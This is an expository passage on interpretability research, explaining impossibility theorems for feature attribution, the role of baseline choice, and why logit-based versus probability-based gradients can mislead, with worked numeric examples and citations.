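*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines a common use of attribution, inferring how a model would behave if one input changed. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve the decision, and a doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark.

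The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, which may be a single reference input or a whole data set. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

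The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

Under these conditions, no test based only on the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. Suppose a user wants to test whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. If the test is guaranteed to recognise rising models with probability p, its guaranteed probability of recognising falling models is at most 1 − p, a limit that a coin flip already reaches with p = ½.

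Suppose f has a single input, x = 2, and the baseline is 0. Completeness then forces the score to equal f(2) − f(0).

| Function | f(0) | f(2) | Score | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| x + 2 ReLU(1 − x) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first two functions have the same score, but one rises at x = 2 and the other falls. The third has a score of zero although it behaves exactly like the first near x = 2. The score depends on how the function behaves at the baseline, far from the input, and a flexible model can change there without changing near the input.

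#### How much does the theorem rule out?

The theorem is about guarantees over all models in a class, so it doesn't imply that scores are useless for every trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the result with the prediction from its score. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images. The image tests changed single pixels, so they provide little evidence about whether a heatmap can identify an important region.

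The result does not apply to several approaches. In a linear model, the standard methods recover the effects correctly. In any model that has a gradient, the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. A user can also run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For a model whose output can't change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect dependence on a group of ten pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. In their example, the output depends on the pixels if it changes by more than 1% when they change by 5%.

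The basic relevance rule also falls outside the theorem, but it can still get the sign of a larger change wrong, because its scores are gradient times input whether or not the ReLU network has biases. Without biases, the rule is complete relative to an input of zeros, but the network can't produce arbitrary local behaviour because doubling the input always doubles the output. Networks with biases can produce such behaviour, but the biases receive part of the relevance, so the input scores are no longer complete.

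#### Naming the baseline

Defenders can also use the scores for a narrower purpose, to explain why the output differs from the output at one particular reference rather than to predict what would happen near the input. The scores then add up to that difference by definition, but when inputs interact, there is still more than one way to divide it among them.

An input's score has a clear meaning only if the user states the reference value it is measured against. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) encoded the same images of digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 0, and adjusted the network so that its outputs didn't change. Gradient times input still gave different maps for the two encodings. For example, suppose the output equals the value of one pixel, 0.8. That pixel scores 0.8. In the shifted encoding the pixel is −0.2 and the network adds a bias of 1, so the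 output is still 0.8 but the pixel scores −0.2. The scores differ because gradient times input measures from zero, which is black in the first encoding and white in the second. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both encodings when the reference was a black image.

The best reference depends on the comparison of interest. For a medical scan, it might be the same patient's scan without the disease. Such an image rarely exists, so a researcher must approximate it. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that, if the model's gradients are bounded and don't change too abruptly, a reference closer to the ideal one gives a tighter upper limit on the error in the scores. The actual error may not decrease as this limit does.

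### Which output should the scores explain?

Classifiers and language models produce a number called a logit for each class or token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Relevance propagation often starts from one logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a single logit doesn't determine any probability. If we add the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit, the softmax cancels it:

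exp(zᵢ + g) / Σₖ exp(zₖ + g) = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The probabilities and the training loss stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g. Since g can be any function, the right choice of g can give an individual logit any gradient.

Suppose a network with two inputs has a cat logit of 2x₁ and a dog logit of x₂. Adding g = 5x₂ − 2x₁ to both gives a cat logit of 5x₂ and a dog logit of 6x₂ − 2x₁. The table shows the gradients at (1, 1), where both versions give "cat" a probability of 0.73.

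| Output explained | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Dog logit | (0, 1) | (−2, 6) |
| Cat logit minus dog logit | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Cat probability | (0.39, −0.20) | (0.39, −0.20) |

Explaining the cat logit would credit only x₁ in the original network and only x₂ in the altered one, although both always make the same predictions. A deletion test that measures logits has the same flaw. Setting x₂ to zero leaves the cat logit unchanged in the original network and lowers it by 5 in the altered one, while the probability of "cat" rises to 0.88 in both. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy.

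*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the problem on VGG19, an image classifier. A modification that preserved all the probabilities made heatmaps based on logits highlight the upper left corner, whatever the class, while heatmaps based on probabilities didn't change. The tampering was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could also produce models with the same outputs near an input and very different logit gradients.

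In practice, logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a class's logit comes to reflect how typical the image is of that class. Gradients became more informative when they trained networks to strengthen this relationship, and less informative when they trained networks to weaken it. If they are right, the gradient of the cat logit partly shows what makes an image look like a typical cat photograph, which may differ from what makes the network choose "cat" over "dog".

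Probabilities also have a disadvantage, because their gradients almost vanish when the network is confident. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by p(1 − p), which is only about 0.00005 when the logits differ by 10. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based and integration-based methods located the relevant pixels better when they explained logits than when they explained probabilities.

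A difference between two logits avoids both problems, since g cancels and the softmax doesn't flatten the gradient. With more than two classes, one can subtract the average of all the logits from one class's logit, or use the log-odds of that class against all the others. If a relevance rule treats positive and negative contributions differently, it is safer to combine the logits into a single output before the backward pass. Such a rule normalises each logit's contributions separately, so subtracting two finished maps may not cancel g.

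The scores depend on which classes are being contrasted. Fur may contribute almost nothing to "cat rather than dog" but a great deal to "cat rather than car", and both sets of scores can be correct for the same photograph.
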